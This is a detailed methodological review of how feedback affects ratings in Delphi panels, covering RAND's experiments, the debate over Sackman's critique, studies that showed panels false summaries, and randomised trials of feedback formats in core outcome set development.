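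Another check is to look only at middling first ratings, which have less room to regress toward the mean. In *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority*, participants rated how trustworthy faces looked and repeated the task after half an hour. They moved toward the group's rating in 46% of cases, kept their first rating in 28% and moved away in 26%. Conformity can't explain the moves away, so a good part of the movement was probably noise. The effect of the group was weaker but still significant when the researchers analyzed only faces first rated 4 or 5.

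### Designs that separate the causes

A no-feedback arm is a randomly chosen group that rates again without seeing the summary, as in the experiment with the 54 women. RAND's researchers also tried the idea. Noise, second thoughts and better understanding from rereading the item should affect both arms equally, so the difference between them is the effect of feedback. If the feedback includes comments as well as numbers, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reasons in the comments from conformity. Separating the two would require a third arm that reads the comments without the numbers.

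If nobody ran such an arm, asking raters twice before showing any feedback is a partial substitute. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends using one baseline measurement to select people or calculate their change, and another, preferably from a different occasion, as the predictor in the analysis. An organiser could group raters by their first rating and calculate each one's change from the second. Raters who were 3 points from the mean on the first rating would be 2.1 points from it on the second, so any movement toward the mean after feedback would no longer include that initial regression. However, changes that came from further reflection would still be counted as feedback effects, and the panel would have to complete an extra questionnaire.

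False feedback needs no correction for noise. Suppose the organiser randomly shows half the panel a median of 5 and the other half a median of 7. If the second-round means of the two halves then differ by 0.4 points, the pull is 0.4 divided by the 2-point gap between the medians, or 0.2. The assignment has to be independent of the members' own ratings, which it was not in the face experiments. This design gives good evidence that the displayed number caused the change, but it doesn't show whether members took the number as evidence or felt pressure to agree. It also deceives the panel, so an organiser could hardly use the resulting ratings for a real decision.

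Experiments on whole panels need many participants, because members who respond to the same median do not give independent ratings. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, calculate that comparing panels of five with panels of nine would take 840 participants. They propose showing each participant a set of answers collected beforehand, so that one person can stand in for a panel and the main experiment needs only 120. In their own trial, 252 people made ten yes-or-no forecasts and saw two answers against theirs for every one in favour, all with reasons. They changed at most just over one answer in ten. Some of those changes may have been second thoughts rather than responses to feedback, because the trial had no arm without feedback. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions usually change much more in real Delphi surveys and suggest that rating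 scales may give more scope for gradual change, but such scales also give more scope for noise.

A fresh panel drawn from the same population can help separate the effect of the comments from the effect of seeing others' ratings. Suppose the original panel's mean rises from 5 to 7 after its members see both. The organiser then gives the fresh panel only the comments, with any hint of how others rated removed. If the fresh panel averages 7, the reasons in the comments probably explain the rise, but if it averages 5, the displayed ratings are the more likely explanation. The comparison needs large panels. With a standard deviation of 2.3, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 1 point with ten raters in each panel, and 0.33 with 100 in each.

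### How long conformity lasts

Asking people again in private several days later can show whether the group changed their minds or only their answers. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, used the face-rating task with delays of 1 day, 3 days, 7 days and 3 months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, the students saw invented average ratings, supposedly from 200 other students, which matched their own only a quarter of the time. These averages still affected the students' ratings after 1 and 3 days, but there was no evidence of an effect after 7 days or 3 months. Yu and Chen add that without controlling for regression to the mean, the students would have appeared to conform even after 3 months.

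Huang and colleagues interpret the few days of persistence as a short-lived change in private opinion, because public compliance alone should have ended with the session. The three-day limit is less certain than their paper's title suggests. The students briefly saw each of hundreds of group ratings on a matter of little consequence, whereas panelists may study a real summary over several rounds. A follow-up study, *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, only partly supports persistence. Its 37 participants rated faces higher a day after seeing higher ratings from their peers, but did not rate faces lower after seeing lower ones.

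Comparing people's responses in public and in private gives more direct evidence of pressure to agree. *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* reports that people shifted their preferences among abstract images further toward those of a higher-ranking partner in public than in private. Delphi participants answer in private, so they should feel less of this pressure.

An organiser could use the delayed test with little extra work by sending the panel the same items a few weeks after the final round, without the summary or the members' earlier scores. If the ratings spread out again, some of the agreement was temporary. If they stay together, the members may have adopted the group's view, or they may remember their earlier answers and want to be consistent.

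## Laboratory panels: values against facts, true against false feedback

RAND tested the Delphi method in experiments in the spring and summer of 1968. Most of the panelists were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 14 groups of 11 to 30, the panelists gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions, such as how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. Because these questions had known answers, Dalkey could check whether a student who changed her answer was moving toward the group, the truth, or both. Nobody can make that check for a rating of how important fatigue is, and much of the dispute about Delphi panels on values concerns what could replace it.

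### Two pulls on a factual answer

The further a student's first answer was from the group's median, the more likely she was to change it. The relation was nearly linear up to about twice the distance between the median and the quartile on her side, and erratic beyond that, partly because few answers lay so far out. The students also saw the two quartiles, and many more of them moved exactly to the nearest quartile than a general drift toward the median would explain. Moving there was just enough to put a student in the middle half of the group. She may have wanted to stop standing out, or thought the quartile was a fair compromise between her own guess and everyone else's.

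Distance from the median also predicted how far the students moved. But Dalkey found that among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed their answers more. He described this as two forces, a strong "pull of the median" and a much weaker pull of the truth.

People moved toward a number they had never seen partly because students with more accurate first answers tended to keep them. Dalkey called the students who kept their answer to a question holdouts and those who changed it swingers. Suppose the true answer is 100 and a group has equal numbers of holdouts, who average 90, and swingers, who average 50. The group's average is 70. If the swingers move halfway to it, they average 60 and the group averages 75, which is closer to the truth although nobody has learnt anything about the question.

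This mechanism cannot make a group more accurate than its holdouts if the holdouts were more accurate to begin with. Yet the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions in the first round and on 125 in the second. Dalkey suspected that feedback somehow brought out knowledge the students had not used in the first round, but he could not tell how from his data.

The gain in accuracy was modest. Over 220 questions, the second-round median was more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. When the median changed, it became more accurate 64% of the time, which is unlikely to be chance. In each of the eleven groups counted, at least as many medians improved as worsened.

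The answers converged more than they improved. For a given amount of dispersion, the group's average error was larger in the second round than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Anyone who used the narrow second-round range to estimate the group's error would have been overconfident.

### Thinking again, and reading reasons

Two of the experiments tested whether the students would have improved simply by answering twice. In the first, one group saw no feedback until the third round, and a control group saw it before the second. The first two rounds were a day apart. In the second experiment, a single group answered twice, half an hour apart, then saw feedback before a third round. Each group answered 20 questions, and the table counts those on which its median improved, stayed the same or worsened.

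| Group | Round 2 against round 1 | Round 3 against round 2 | Round 3 against round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, feedback only before round 3 | 9 better, 2 same, 9 worse | 6 better, 8 same, 6 worse | 9 better, 2 same, 9 worse |
| First experiment, feedback before rounds 2 and 3 | 8 better, 7 same, 5 worse | 5 better, 11 same, 4 worse | 10 better, 4 same, 6 worse |
| Second experiment, feedback only before round 3 | 4 better, 9 same, 7 worse | 9 better, 6 same, 5 worse | 10 better, 4 same, 6 worse |

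Dalkey interprets these results as showing that answering again without feedback brings no improvement, or even makes the answers worse, while the same groups improved once they saw feedback. The table supports the first claim, but the groups improved after feedback only in the second experiment. In the first, late feedback improved six medians and worsened six. With numbers this small, a split of 8 better and 5 worse could also easily be chance, so these two experiments alone are weak evidence that feedback makes a panel more accurate.

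They are even less informative about values. The table reports the accuracy of medians, but the median of a normative panel is neither accurate nor inaccurate. The table also does not show how much the answers narrow when people merely think again, which the organiser of such a panel would want to know.

Dalkey concluded from one experiment that asking for written reasons and feeding them back did not make the answers more accurate either. One group followed RAND's practice of asking the outlying members for reasons, and read a summary of them before the third round. A control group wrote explanations only in the third round, and nobody circulated them. None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant. In another experiment, with circulated reasons but no control group, the answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse.

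Dalkey wanted students' revisions to depend less on the median and more on the truth. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried telling each student only her percentile in the group, so that she would know whether her answer was unusual but have no number to aim for. This brought no improvement over showing the median and quartiles. When they added a relevant fact to the usual summary, however, accuracy rose significantly and the students changed more of their answers.

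The contrast between reasons and facts makes sense, because the reasons came from other students who did not know the answer, whereas the fact was new information. This distinction may also apply to value judgements. For example, members of a panel rating the importance of fatigue have a better reason to change their ratings if they learn how many patients give up work because of it than if they learn that the panel's median rating is 8.

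### Dalkey's tests for value judgements

For a normative rating, an organiser can measure only the distance from the median. If the panel moves toward a displayed 7, she can estimate how much the 7 influenced it, but she can't tell whether panellists were also moving toward a better answer. She can't rely on the holdouts either. On the almanac questions they were usually better informed, and Dalkey could verify this. On a question of value they may be the most thoughtful panellists or just the most stubborn.

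RAND's 1968 experiments used only factual questions, but Dalkey also suggested how to check three things that should hold if a value question has a correct answer: ratings are not capricious, they converge after feedback, and similar groups agree. He asked only that most judgements meet these conditions.

Asking people the same question twice may not reveal capriciousness, because they may remember their first answer and repeat it. Dalkey therefore proposed looking at how the group's ratings are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the scale, or pile up at both ends in a U shape, people may be answering arbitrarily. But a U shape can also come from two camps that want different things and hold firm, considered views. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978), a review of the early research, cites work by Derian and Morize in which subgroups with consistent opinions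 clustered together. Derian and Morize advised decision-makers to study the subgroups instead of the pooled opinion.

For agreement between groups, Dalkey required that two very similar groups reach similar judgements and also move in the same direction after feedback. The second requirement is useful because a group's median doesn't change if its members only move toward it. So if two separate panels both begin with a median of 5 and both medians rise to 6, something other than the displayed number has moved both panels the same way. That is probably the nearest thing to a pull of the truth that anyone could observe in a normative panel. But the cause could also be a shared prejudice, or an ambiguous item that both panels understood better on a second reading.

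He justified the convergence test partly by analogy with factual questions, where answers do converge. He also argued that people trying to get something right should respond to what others think. But in a footnote he mentioned some evidence that people converge very little when they express personal values, in the sense of "this is how I feel about this question".

The footnote gives no figures, but it matters for how organisers word their items. Nobody else's rating can correct a sincere answer to "How much do you enjoy opera?", but a rater asked "How much should the city spend on opera?" has reason to consider what others want and know. Many Delphi items can be read either way. A panelist who reads "How important is fatigue?" as a question about her own life has little reason to change her rating, while one who reads it as a question about patients in general has more reason to.

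### Values that converged like facts

RAND tried the value tests two years later. In *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, Dalkey and Rourke (1971) asked two groups of UCLA students to list what they considered important in higher education and in the quality of life, and then to rate the items. The ratings of most items were roughly bell-shaped, and they correlated highly between groups and between rating methods. The students changed about as many ratings as they did with factual questions, and the standard deviation shrank by a similar amount. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that the Delphi method is appropriate for values as well as facts.

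All three findings match what Dalkey asked for, but they support the conclusion to different degrees. The single peaks make random answering unlikely. The correlations between groups are better evidence, but both groups were students at the same university. They may share a view of higher education that their parents or California taxpayers do not hold. A high correlation also means only that the groups ranked the items similarly. If one group rated every item two points lower than the other, the correlation would be perfect, but a rule that requires ratings of 7 or more could accept many items from one group and none from the other.

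The comparison with facts is also loose. Dalkey and Rourke acknowledge that performance on factual questions varies greatly with the type of question, and that earlier studies had not established which factual questions should be compared with values. A finding that values converged about as much as facts therefore depends on which factual questions are chosen.

The convergence itself does not support the conclusion at all. Suppose that 95 out of 100 panels would converge if their members were gradually approaching a correct answer, and that 95 out of 100 would also converge if their members were only copying the median. An organiser who sees her panel converge has learnt nothing about which of the two is happening. In the terms of probability theory:

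odds after seeing convergence = odds before × (chance of convergence if the panel is tracking an answer ÷ chance of convergence if it is only conforming)

The fraction here is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, so the odds don't change. Treating convergence as proof of validity assumes that people move because the group's rating is good evidence, which is what the test was supposed to establish. Even on factual questions, where the range of answers generally narrowed, 51 of the 220 medians moved away from the truth.

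Dalkey could answer that convergence is not automatic. If people converge on what a university should aim for but not on how they personally feel, perhaps only the first kind of question has something to get right. This is a fair point, but conformity could produce the same difference. Nobody expects a group to share one taste in opera, so a person with unusual tastes feels little pressure to change them, while people do expect a committee drawing up objectives to agree. A panel's failure to converge can therefore be evidence against his assumption of a common answer, even though convergence is not evidence for it.

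Ratings given before any feedback are more informative, because panelists who haven't seen anyone else's answers can't agree by copying. If two panels' first-round medians are close, the panels share either a good judgement or a bias. If the medians are 5 and 7, feedback may produce a narrow consensus around each, and either one would look convincing on its own.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

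RAND published an attack on its own Delphi method in *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the usual procedure with professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people, such as those of the American Psychological Association. He objected to vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues, and the lack of a consistent way to define or select experts. He called the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

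Sackman concluded that the conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted companies, institutions and governments to stop using it, except perhaps as an informal exercise to stimulate ideas, until experiments had established its principles. He recommended replacing it with rigorous questionnaires designed by social scientists trained in psychological measurement.

Sackman judged the method more firmly than his evidence about its results supported. He had not surveyed all its applications, and he admitted that the evidence suggested, but did not prove, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also argued that an expert estimate remains suspect until somebody checks it against an independent, verifiable standard. That is a reasonable demand for forecasts, but on questions of value, neither a panel nor the surveys he preferred can meet it. A good survey can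 offer a properly drawn sample of people who have not seen one another's answers, which removes group suggestion but does not show that their values are right.

In 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* gave a whole issue to responses to Sackman's critique. OBrien reports that Olaf Helmer, who had developed the method with Dalkey, called the critique "singularly vituperative" and blamed it almost entirely on misconceptions. But Helmer accepted that the method was open to many justified criticisms and needed much more research. Twiss thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support, but that RAND's decision to publish them had given them some credence.

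Helmer maintained that experiments showed Delphi to be slightly better than other procedures. The studies OBrien cites had mixed results. One found Delphi estimates more accurate than those of committees or plain questionnaires, and another found that Delphi panels produced more and better ideas than face-to-face groups. In a third, Delphi ranked last of three methods on the quality of the solution. Some of the comparisons were also unfair to one method. In a forecasting experiment by Campbell, the Delphi groups did better than the face-to-face groups, but Campbell had kept the meetings leaderless and divided them into fixed periods to match the Delphi rounds. OBrien concluded that the method remained unproven after 25 years of use.

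None of these comparisons rules out group suggestion, since a panel can be accurate about facts and still be suggestible about values. Research on anonymity seems more relevant. OBrien counted 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared signed with unsigned questionnaires, and 13 of them found no difference in the answers. He took this as evidence that anonymity matters less than Delphi's supporters claim. But those studies tested whether people answer differently when they sign their names, so they provide little evidence about what people do when they learn that everyone else disagrees with them.

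Sackman and OBrien stressed that experts and laypeople often give much the same answers, which undermines the claim that Delphi needs experts. In a study for a Jewish charity in Cleveland, researchers, people involved in the services and lay community leaders estimated the relative value of those services, and their estimates correlated surprisingly well. In another study, experts and non-experts produced almost identical goals for education. OBrien counts such results against the method, but for values they are among the better evidence in its favour, because Dalkey tested for agreement between different groups. They are also stronger evidence than agreement between two groups of UCLA students, although the groups in each study still came from the same community or country.

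Nutt compared health plans drawn up by experts with plans drawn up by consumers. He judged the experts' plans to be of considerably higher quality, but the consumers' plans were more innovative, and the experts found them unacceptable. A panel combining both groups would have produced a median between two groups that disagreed about what was acceptable.

### When the summary is false

False feedback directly tests for group suggestion. OBrien cites three early experiments that used it, by Cyphert and Gant, by Francis, and by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer. Cyphert and Gant were using Delphi to collect opinions in teacher education. Francis's experiment, for a doctoral thesis, examined the effects of majority opinion and of more and less confident experts. In all three experiments, the second-round mean moved toward the false feedback. OBrien inferred that a Delphi can "modify or guide opinion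 as well as collect consensus about it". He reports the direction of the shifts but not their size, which matters in practice because a shift of 0.1 points would seldom change which items a panel accepts, while a shift of a whole point could change most of a list.

A larger experiment in 1977 used false feedback on both facts and values. Two groups of thirty United States Air Force officers, all studying for a master's degree in business administration, took part in a Delphi of thirty factual statements. Each group saw false summaries for a different fifteen statements and true summaries for the rest, so every statement had one group that saw the true summary and one that saw a false one. Another group of officers followed a similar procedure with statements about values.

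The false summaries were highly successful at bringing the officers to the ratings the experimenter had chosen, in both the panel on values and the panel on facts. They also affected how far the ratings converged and how stable they were. Organisers treat convergence and stability as signs that a panel has finished, so someone who manipulates a panel can influence those signs as well as the result.

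Reaching a target does not show whether values moved as far as facts, since some targets are closer than others. The closest available comparison of distance is Dalkey and Rourke's finding that the standard deviation shrank by similar amounts for both, but they used honest feedback and a doubtful set of facts. Together the two experiments make it unlikely that value ratings are much harder to move, but they do not show that feedback affects both equally. A good test would give the same people factual and normative items on the same scale, displace every group summary by two points, and compare the shifts in their ratings.

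More rounds strengthened the officers' response to false feedback instead of helping them notice that it was wrong. Both the pull model and Friedkin and Johnsen's model predict this, because a rater who keeps seeing the same false median moves closer to it each time. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, however, she levels off before she reaches it.

Competence does not seem to protect panelists much against false feedback. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. They had more than enough training to make reasonable estimates, yet most tended to move toward a false group response, and further rounds strengthened this effect. Tolon concluded that knowing the subject is not enough to make somebody a good Delphi panelist.

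Confidence changed in opposite directions in the two experiments. Air Force officers who saw false summaries became less confident overall, and confidence ratings drifted toward the middle of the scale. Most of Tolon's participants became more confident over the rounds, even though they were moving toward a false group response. Perhaps apparent agreement is more reassuring when a question clearly has one answer. Rising confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that a panel is getting closer to the truth.

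A defender of the method can fairly object that people misled by false feedback may still be right to rely on feedback in general. A doctor who receives another patient's blood test by mistake will probably prescribe the wrong drug, but it is still sensible to rely on blood tests. Similarly, a panelist who believes that thirty competent colleagues disagree with her may be sensible to move, and the fault lies with whoever falsified the feedback. The objection works well for facts, because researchers can check how often honest medians are close to the truth, as RAND did, but no such check exists for values. The experiments don't settle whether the panelists were reasonable to move, but they show that a panel can converge on a number chosen by the organiser, so agreement alone is no evidence that the number is right.

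### Honest feedback on what is relevant

*Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) shows that the figure displayed to panelists matters even when it is true. It compared responses to different levels of true feedback in five real Delphi studies. The panelists were psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, occupational therapists and social workers from around the world who had experience of treating people with schizophrenia. They judged whether each of 160 to 184 aspects of functioning was relevant to assessing or treating such patients. Before the third round, they saw their own earlier answer and the percentage of the panel that had called the item relevant. The analysis covers only the 628 people who completed both rounds, so dropout between rounds cannot explain the changes.

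Panelists changed only 11% of about 107,600 judgements, and half the panelists changed fewer than 8% of theirs. But they could answer only "relevant" or "not relevant", so someone whose opinion moved from strongly against to slightly against would have given the same answer twice. These figures therefore probably understate how much people's opinions shifted.

The share of the panel calling an item relevant usually rose in the next round if the percentage displayed was at least 75%, and usually fell if it was lower. The changes were larger the further the percentage was from 75%. The odds that agreement would increase were about 15 times higher for items above the threshold than below it. Age, gender, profession, years of experience and region had no significant effect on whether people changed their minds.

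Above the threshold, the changes look like ordinary conformity. On average, about 12% of a panelist's second-round answers disagreed with the group, and she changed nearly half of these to agree with it. She changed only about 4% of the answers that already agreed. Some of the switching was probably noise.

Barrios and colleagues describe opinions below the threshold as shifting against the group, but this does not fit items with less than 50% support. If only 40% call an item relevant, the majority thinks it is not, and a further fall in support increases agreement. Between 50% and 75%, panelists saw that most of their colleagues supported an item, and support then fell. This is surprising because a simple pull toward the majority would have raised it.

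The instructions may explain this. The researchers had told the panelists that the final list should be as short as possible while still covering the most relevant needs. A nurse who sees 60% support for an item may conclude that it is useful but not essential, and drop it to keep the list short. If so, the panelists were using the percentage to judge whether an item belonged on a short list, and a different instruction might have moved the turning point.

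Random noise would have produced a different pattern, with very high and very low percentages drifting back toward the middle. Second thoughts are harder to rule out, because all the panelists saw feedback. People who rerate a long list with instructions to keep it short might become stricter about doubtful items and surer of the essential ones without seeing anyone else's ratings.

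## Randomised trials inside real panels

An organiser can test how a summary affects ratings by randomly giving members different summaries and comparing their later ratings. Most such trials have been in medicine, in panels that were already choosing a core outcome set. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) point out in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* that a core set has no correct answer, so the ratings are normative. These panels are also more realistic than studies in which students rate strangers' faces, because the members know and care about what they are rating, and researchers are supposed to use the resulting list.

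Such panels are also common. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, cite a review in which 77% of the core outcome set studies published in 2018 included a Delphi, compared with 15% of those from 1981 to 2013. A trial adds little work for the organiser, since the second questionnaire has to go out anyway. But its size depends on how many people the project recruits, which is often too few to detect a modest effect.

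### One group's scores or both

Brookes and colleagues ran a trial inside each of three projects. Two were developing core outcome sets, for colorectal cancer surgery and for breast reconstruction, and the third a core information set, the minimum that every patient should hear before surgery for oesophageal cancer. Patients and health professionals, mainly surgeons, rated each item from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). In the second round, everyone saw their first-round scores. A random half also saw a summary of their own group's scores, and the other half saw separate summaries for patients and professionals.

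| | Colorectal | Breast | Oesophageal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in round 1 | 93 | 34 | 67 |
| Patients rating items in rounds 1 and 2 | 97, 86 | 215, 190 | 185, 145 |
| Professionals rating items in rounds 1 and 2 | 98, 78 | 88, 69 | 126, 107 |
| Summary shown | Mean | Percentage rating 7 to 9 | Mean |
| Patient–professional agreement, round 1 | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| Agreement in round 2, own-group feedback | 65% | 82% | 65% |
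| Agreement in round 2, both-groups feedback | 74% | 94% | 78% |
| Standard deviation, own-group feedback | 2.07 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 1.66 | 1.88 to 1.69 |
| Standard deviation, both-groups feedback | 2.25 to 1.73 | 1.59 to 1.54 | 1.81 to 1.37 |

Agreement here is the percentage of items that patients and professionals both kept or both dropped. The second round used the 70% and 15% rule, while the first used a looser one, so only the two second-round rows are comparable.

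The type of feedback made almost no difference to how much people changed their ratings. People in both arms changed about half of their ratings, except the oesophageal professionals, who changed over three quarters. The average change, ignoring direction, was between 0.76 and 1.67 points.

Feedback had some effect on the second-round ratings. Brookes and colleagues compared the two arms' scores item by item, adjusting for the first round. Of 240 comparisons, 21 were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 12. Nineteen of the 21 came from the two cancer projects, where patients and professionals had disagreed more at the start.

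The two arms would also have produced different lists. Among colorectal patients, those who saw only patients' scores kept 15 items and those who saw both groups' scores kept 13, but only nine items were on both lists. The arms disagreed on 22% of the items among colorectal patients, 19% among oesophageal professionals, and 3% to 9% in the other four comparisons. Some of this disagreement is due to chance. In a later trial of obesity surgery items, two arms of 57 and 66 people disagreed on 11% of the items in the first round, before anyone saw feedback. By that rough standard, only the colorectal patients and the oesophageal professionals show a clear effect.

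Agreement between patients and professionals was higher in all three projects when people saw both groups' scores rather than only their own group's. Most of the extra agreement was about what to leave out. In the colorectal project, patients and professionals jointly kept ten items in each arm, but they jointly dropped 24 with both-groups feedback and 20 with own-group feedback. In the breast project, they jointly kept 17 items with both-groups feedback and 16 with own-group feedback, and jointly dropped 15 and 12. The oesophageal percentages are not quite comparable, because the own-group figure covers 29 items and the both-groups figure 51. On the 29 shared items, the average gap between patients' and professionals' mean scores, adjusted for first-round scores, was 0.40 points with own-group feedback and 0.23 with both-groups feedback.

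The pooled standard deviation also fell further with both-groups feedback, as the pull model would predict. Suppose patients average 7 and professionals 5. If everyone moves a quarter of the way toward their own group's mean, each group narrows but the two-point gap between them remains. If everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the midpoint, each group still narrows and the gap also shrinks to 1.5 points. The oesophageal results are the best evidence for this. In the colorectal project, the both-groups arm started with more dispersion and both arms finished at 1.73, so its larger fall may partly reflect its higher starting point. The significance tests also treat items as separate observations although the same people rated all of them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

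The effect of feedback on individual items is hard to predict. Colorectal patients gave passing blood a mean score of 7 in the first round, and professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who saw only patients' scores rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' scores, which is consistent with conformity. The opposite happened with lymph node harvest. Professionals had rated it higher than patients (8 against 7), but 56% of the patients who saw the professionals' scores rated it essential, compared with 74% of those who didn't. With only 42 and 44 patients in the two arms, a gap of this size will sometimes occur by chance among 46 items, so a striking result on one item, including passing blood, is weak evidence of what feedback does.

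### Managers and doctors, and a panel that already agreed

The two-group design goes back to Campbell (1999), *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings*. Earlier observational studies had shown that doctors who use a procedure tend to rate it more highly than those who do not, and that mixed panels reach different judgements from panels of one specialty. In Campbell's trial, British family doctors and health care managers rated whether 240 proposed indicators were valid measures of primary care quality. After the first round, Campbell randomly assigned equal numbers of each profession to see either their own profession's scores or a summary of the whole sample's.

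The managers rated the indicators significantly higher than the doctors did. In the second round, the other profession's ratings influenced people who had seen scores from the whole sample. The trial's abstract gives no effect sizes, but the result shows that one group's standards can affect another group's ratings through a pooled summary, even though nobody can see which scores came from whom.

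In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues compared feedback from the member's own group (patients or professionals), from both groups separately, and from both groups combined. Their panel rated 79 outcomes for localised prostate cancer, and 109 patients and 49 professionals completed the second round. Patients and professionals agreed on 92% of outcomes with own-group feedback, 90% with separate summaries and 87% with a combined one. The standard deviation fell by 0.22, 0.20 and 0.14 points respectively. Only the difference between own-group and combined feedback was statistically significant, and MacLennan and colleagues considered it too small to matter.

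This does not conflict much with the results of Brookes and colleagues. Patients and professionals on the prostate panel had already agreed on 84% to 91% of outcomes in the first round, so participants in all three arms saw similar numbers. If patients average 7.0 and professionals 7.2, a patient who moves halfway to the mean she is shown ends up only 0.1 points higher when that mean is the professionals'. The trial also had only about 15 professionals in each arm. MacLennan, Lam and Williamson (2015), in *Are patients and health care professionals influenced by each other's opinions*, had warned before the results were in that finding no difference would not show that the types of feedback were equivalent.

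### Hiding a member's own earlier rating

Most organisers remind members of their previous score. Meijering and Tobi (2018), in *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, tested this by randomly assigning the experts in a real Delphi to see the group's response either with or without their own first rating. They measured three things:

- Experts who could not see their own rating changed their opinion on relatively more items.
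- They also seemed to move further toward the group's response, though Meijering and Tobi put this more cautiously.
- Agreement among the experts increased by about as much in both arms, with no difference found between them.

Meijering and Tobi also developed two indices of conformity. Any such index needs a rule for awkward cases. A member who already agrees with the group cannot move closer to it, so counting her as "not conforming" would be misleading. A member who moves from 4 to 9 when the group is at 7 overshoots it. An index based only on direction would give her the same score as someone who stopped at 7, while one based on distance from the group would give her a lower score.

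Noise could explain why people moved further toward the group without agreeing more, because it moves extreme ratings inward without narrowing the overall spread. An expert who has forgotten whether she gave a 4 or a 5 will change her rating more often if nothing on the page reminds her. Real conformity should have narrowed the spread, unless the trial was too small to detect the difference. Alternatively, seeing their own scores may encourage people to stand by them, which the three results alone cannot rule out. In either case, an organiser who hides earlier ratings and then counts the changes will probably overestimate the group's influence.

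### Mean, median, percentage or histogram

The same ratings can look quite different depending on the summary. In the earlier example, ten raters gave 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The rater who gave 6 is exactly at the mean but one point below the median.

| Summary | What she sees | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | She is exactly average |
| Median | 7 | She is one point below the middle of the panel |
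| Percentage rating 7 to 9 | 60% | Most members call the item critical and she does not |
| Histogram | All ten scores | Six members are above her and three are far below |

The mean gives her no reason to change her rating, while the median and the percentage both give her a reason to raise it, which would take the item over a 70% threshold. Of the four, only a histogram would show the rater at 2 that she is not alone, which may make it easier for her to keep her rating. The percentage doesn't give members a point on the scale to move to, but a member who knows the consensus rule can use it to see how close the item is to passing and vote accordingly.

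None of these trials randomly compared the four formats. Brookes and colleagues used means in the cancer projects because they are simple, and switched to percentages for breast reconstruction because these showed differences between the groups more clearly. The standard deviation fell by 10% to 24% with means, but with percentages it fell by 3% in one arm and rose slightly in the other, even though people changed about half their ratings. Perhaps percentages lead to less convergence because they don't give people a single rating to move toward. However, the breast panel also began with less dispersion and more agreement, so the format may not have caused the difference.

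Organisers most often show panel members the distribution of scores, a format that these trials have tested least. *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets* (Barrington, Young and Williamson, 2021) reviewed 78 core outcome sets with patients on the panel. Of the 43 that reported the type of feedback, 28 showed the distribution and ten showed only a mean or a median. The prostate trial showed the percentage of members at each score from 1 to 9 in all its arms, so it could not test the effect of showing the distribution.

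The newest trial adds a highlighted list to the usual medians. In *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026) asked surgeons, dietitians and other professionals from 35 countries to rate 97 items for an obesity surgery registry. In the second round, everybody saw their own score and the medians for their own profession, the other professions and the whole panel. One arm also saw the "Top 5" items in each section, those most often rated 7 to 9. The researchers hoped the list would focus attention on the few most important items and so produce a shorter core set.

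Both arms instead accepted more items, rising from 58 to 70 with medians alone and from 53 to 66 with the Top 5 list. Support for the Top 5 items rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points without the list and 3.2 with it. Many of these items already had over 90% support, so the list could add little. The trial was also small, as only 123 of the 272 first-round respondents answered the second round. It assigned people by odd or even record number, which is weaker than true randomisation.

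Chalmers and colleagues suggest that members may have concentrated on reaching consensus and overlooked the aim of prioritising. The pull model offers a simpler explanation, that a displayed median of 7 or more draws hesitant members over the threshold. Support for nausea, for example, rose from 63% to 74% in one arm and from 51% to 75% in the other. Support also rose in an earlier obesity surgery panel, described in *Choosing outcomes for a core outcome set* (Coulman, Brookes and colleagues, 2015). In the first round 168 clinicians and 90 patients rated the items, and 76% of the clinicians and 90% of the patients rated them again after seeing both groups' medians. The number of items that at least 70% of a group rated 8 or 9 rose from 18 to 36 among clinicians and from 25 to 49 among patients.

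Neither study had an arm without median feedback, so ratings could also have risen because panellists reconsidered on their own. But the schizophrenia panels, whose instructions asked for a short list, became less supportive of items below 75%. Instructions may therefore matter as much as the format, and a trial could easily test this by varying both.

### Scores with and without reasons

Members might respond better to arguments than to numbers. Panels also differ in which comments they share. MacFarlane and Zierhut note that some organisers circulate every comment, while others circulate only those from members who gave particularly high or low ratings. Brookes and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Meijering and Tobi in which one arm saw only members' reasons and the other saw the reasons and summary statistics. Opinions changed to a similar degree in both arms, but members who saw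 only reasons agreed less at the end.

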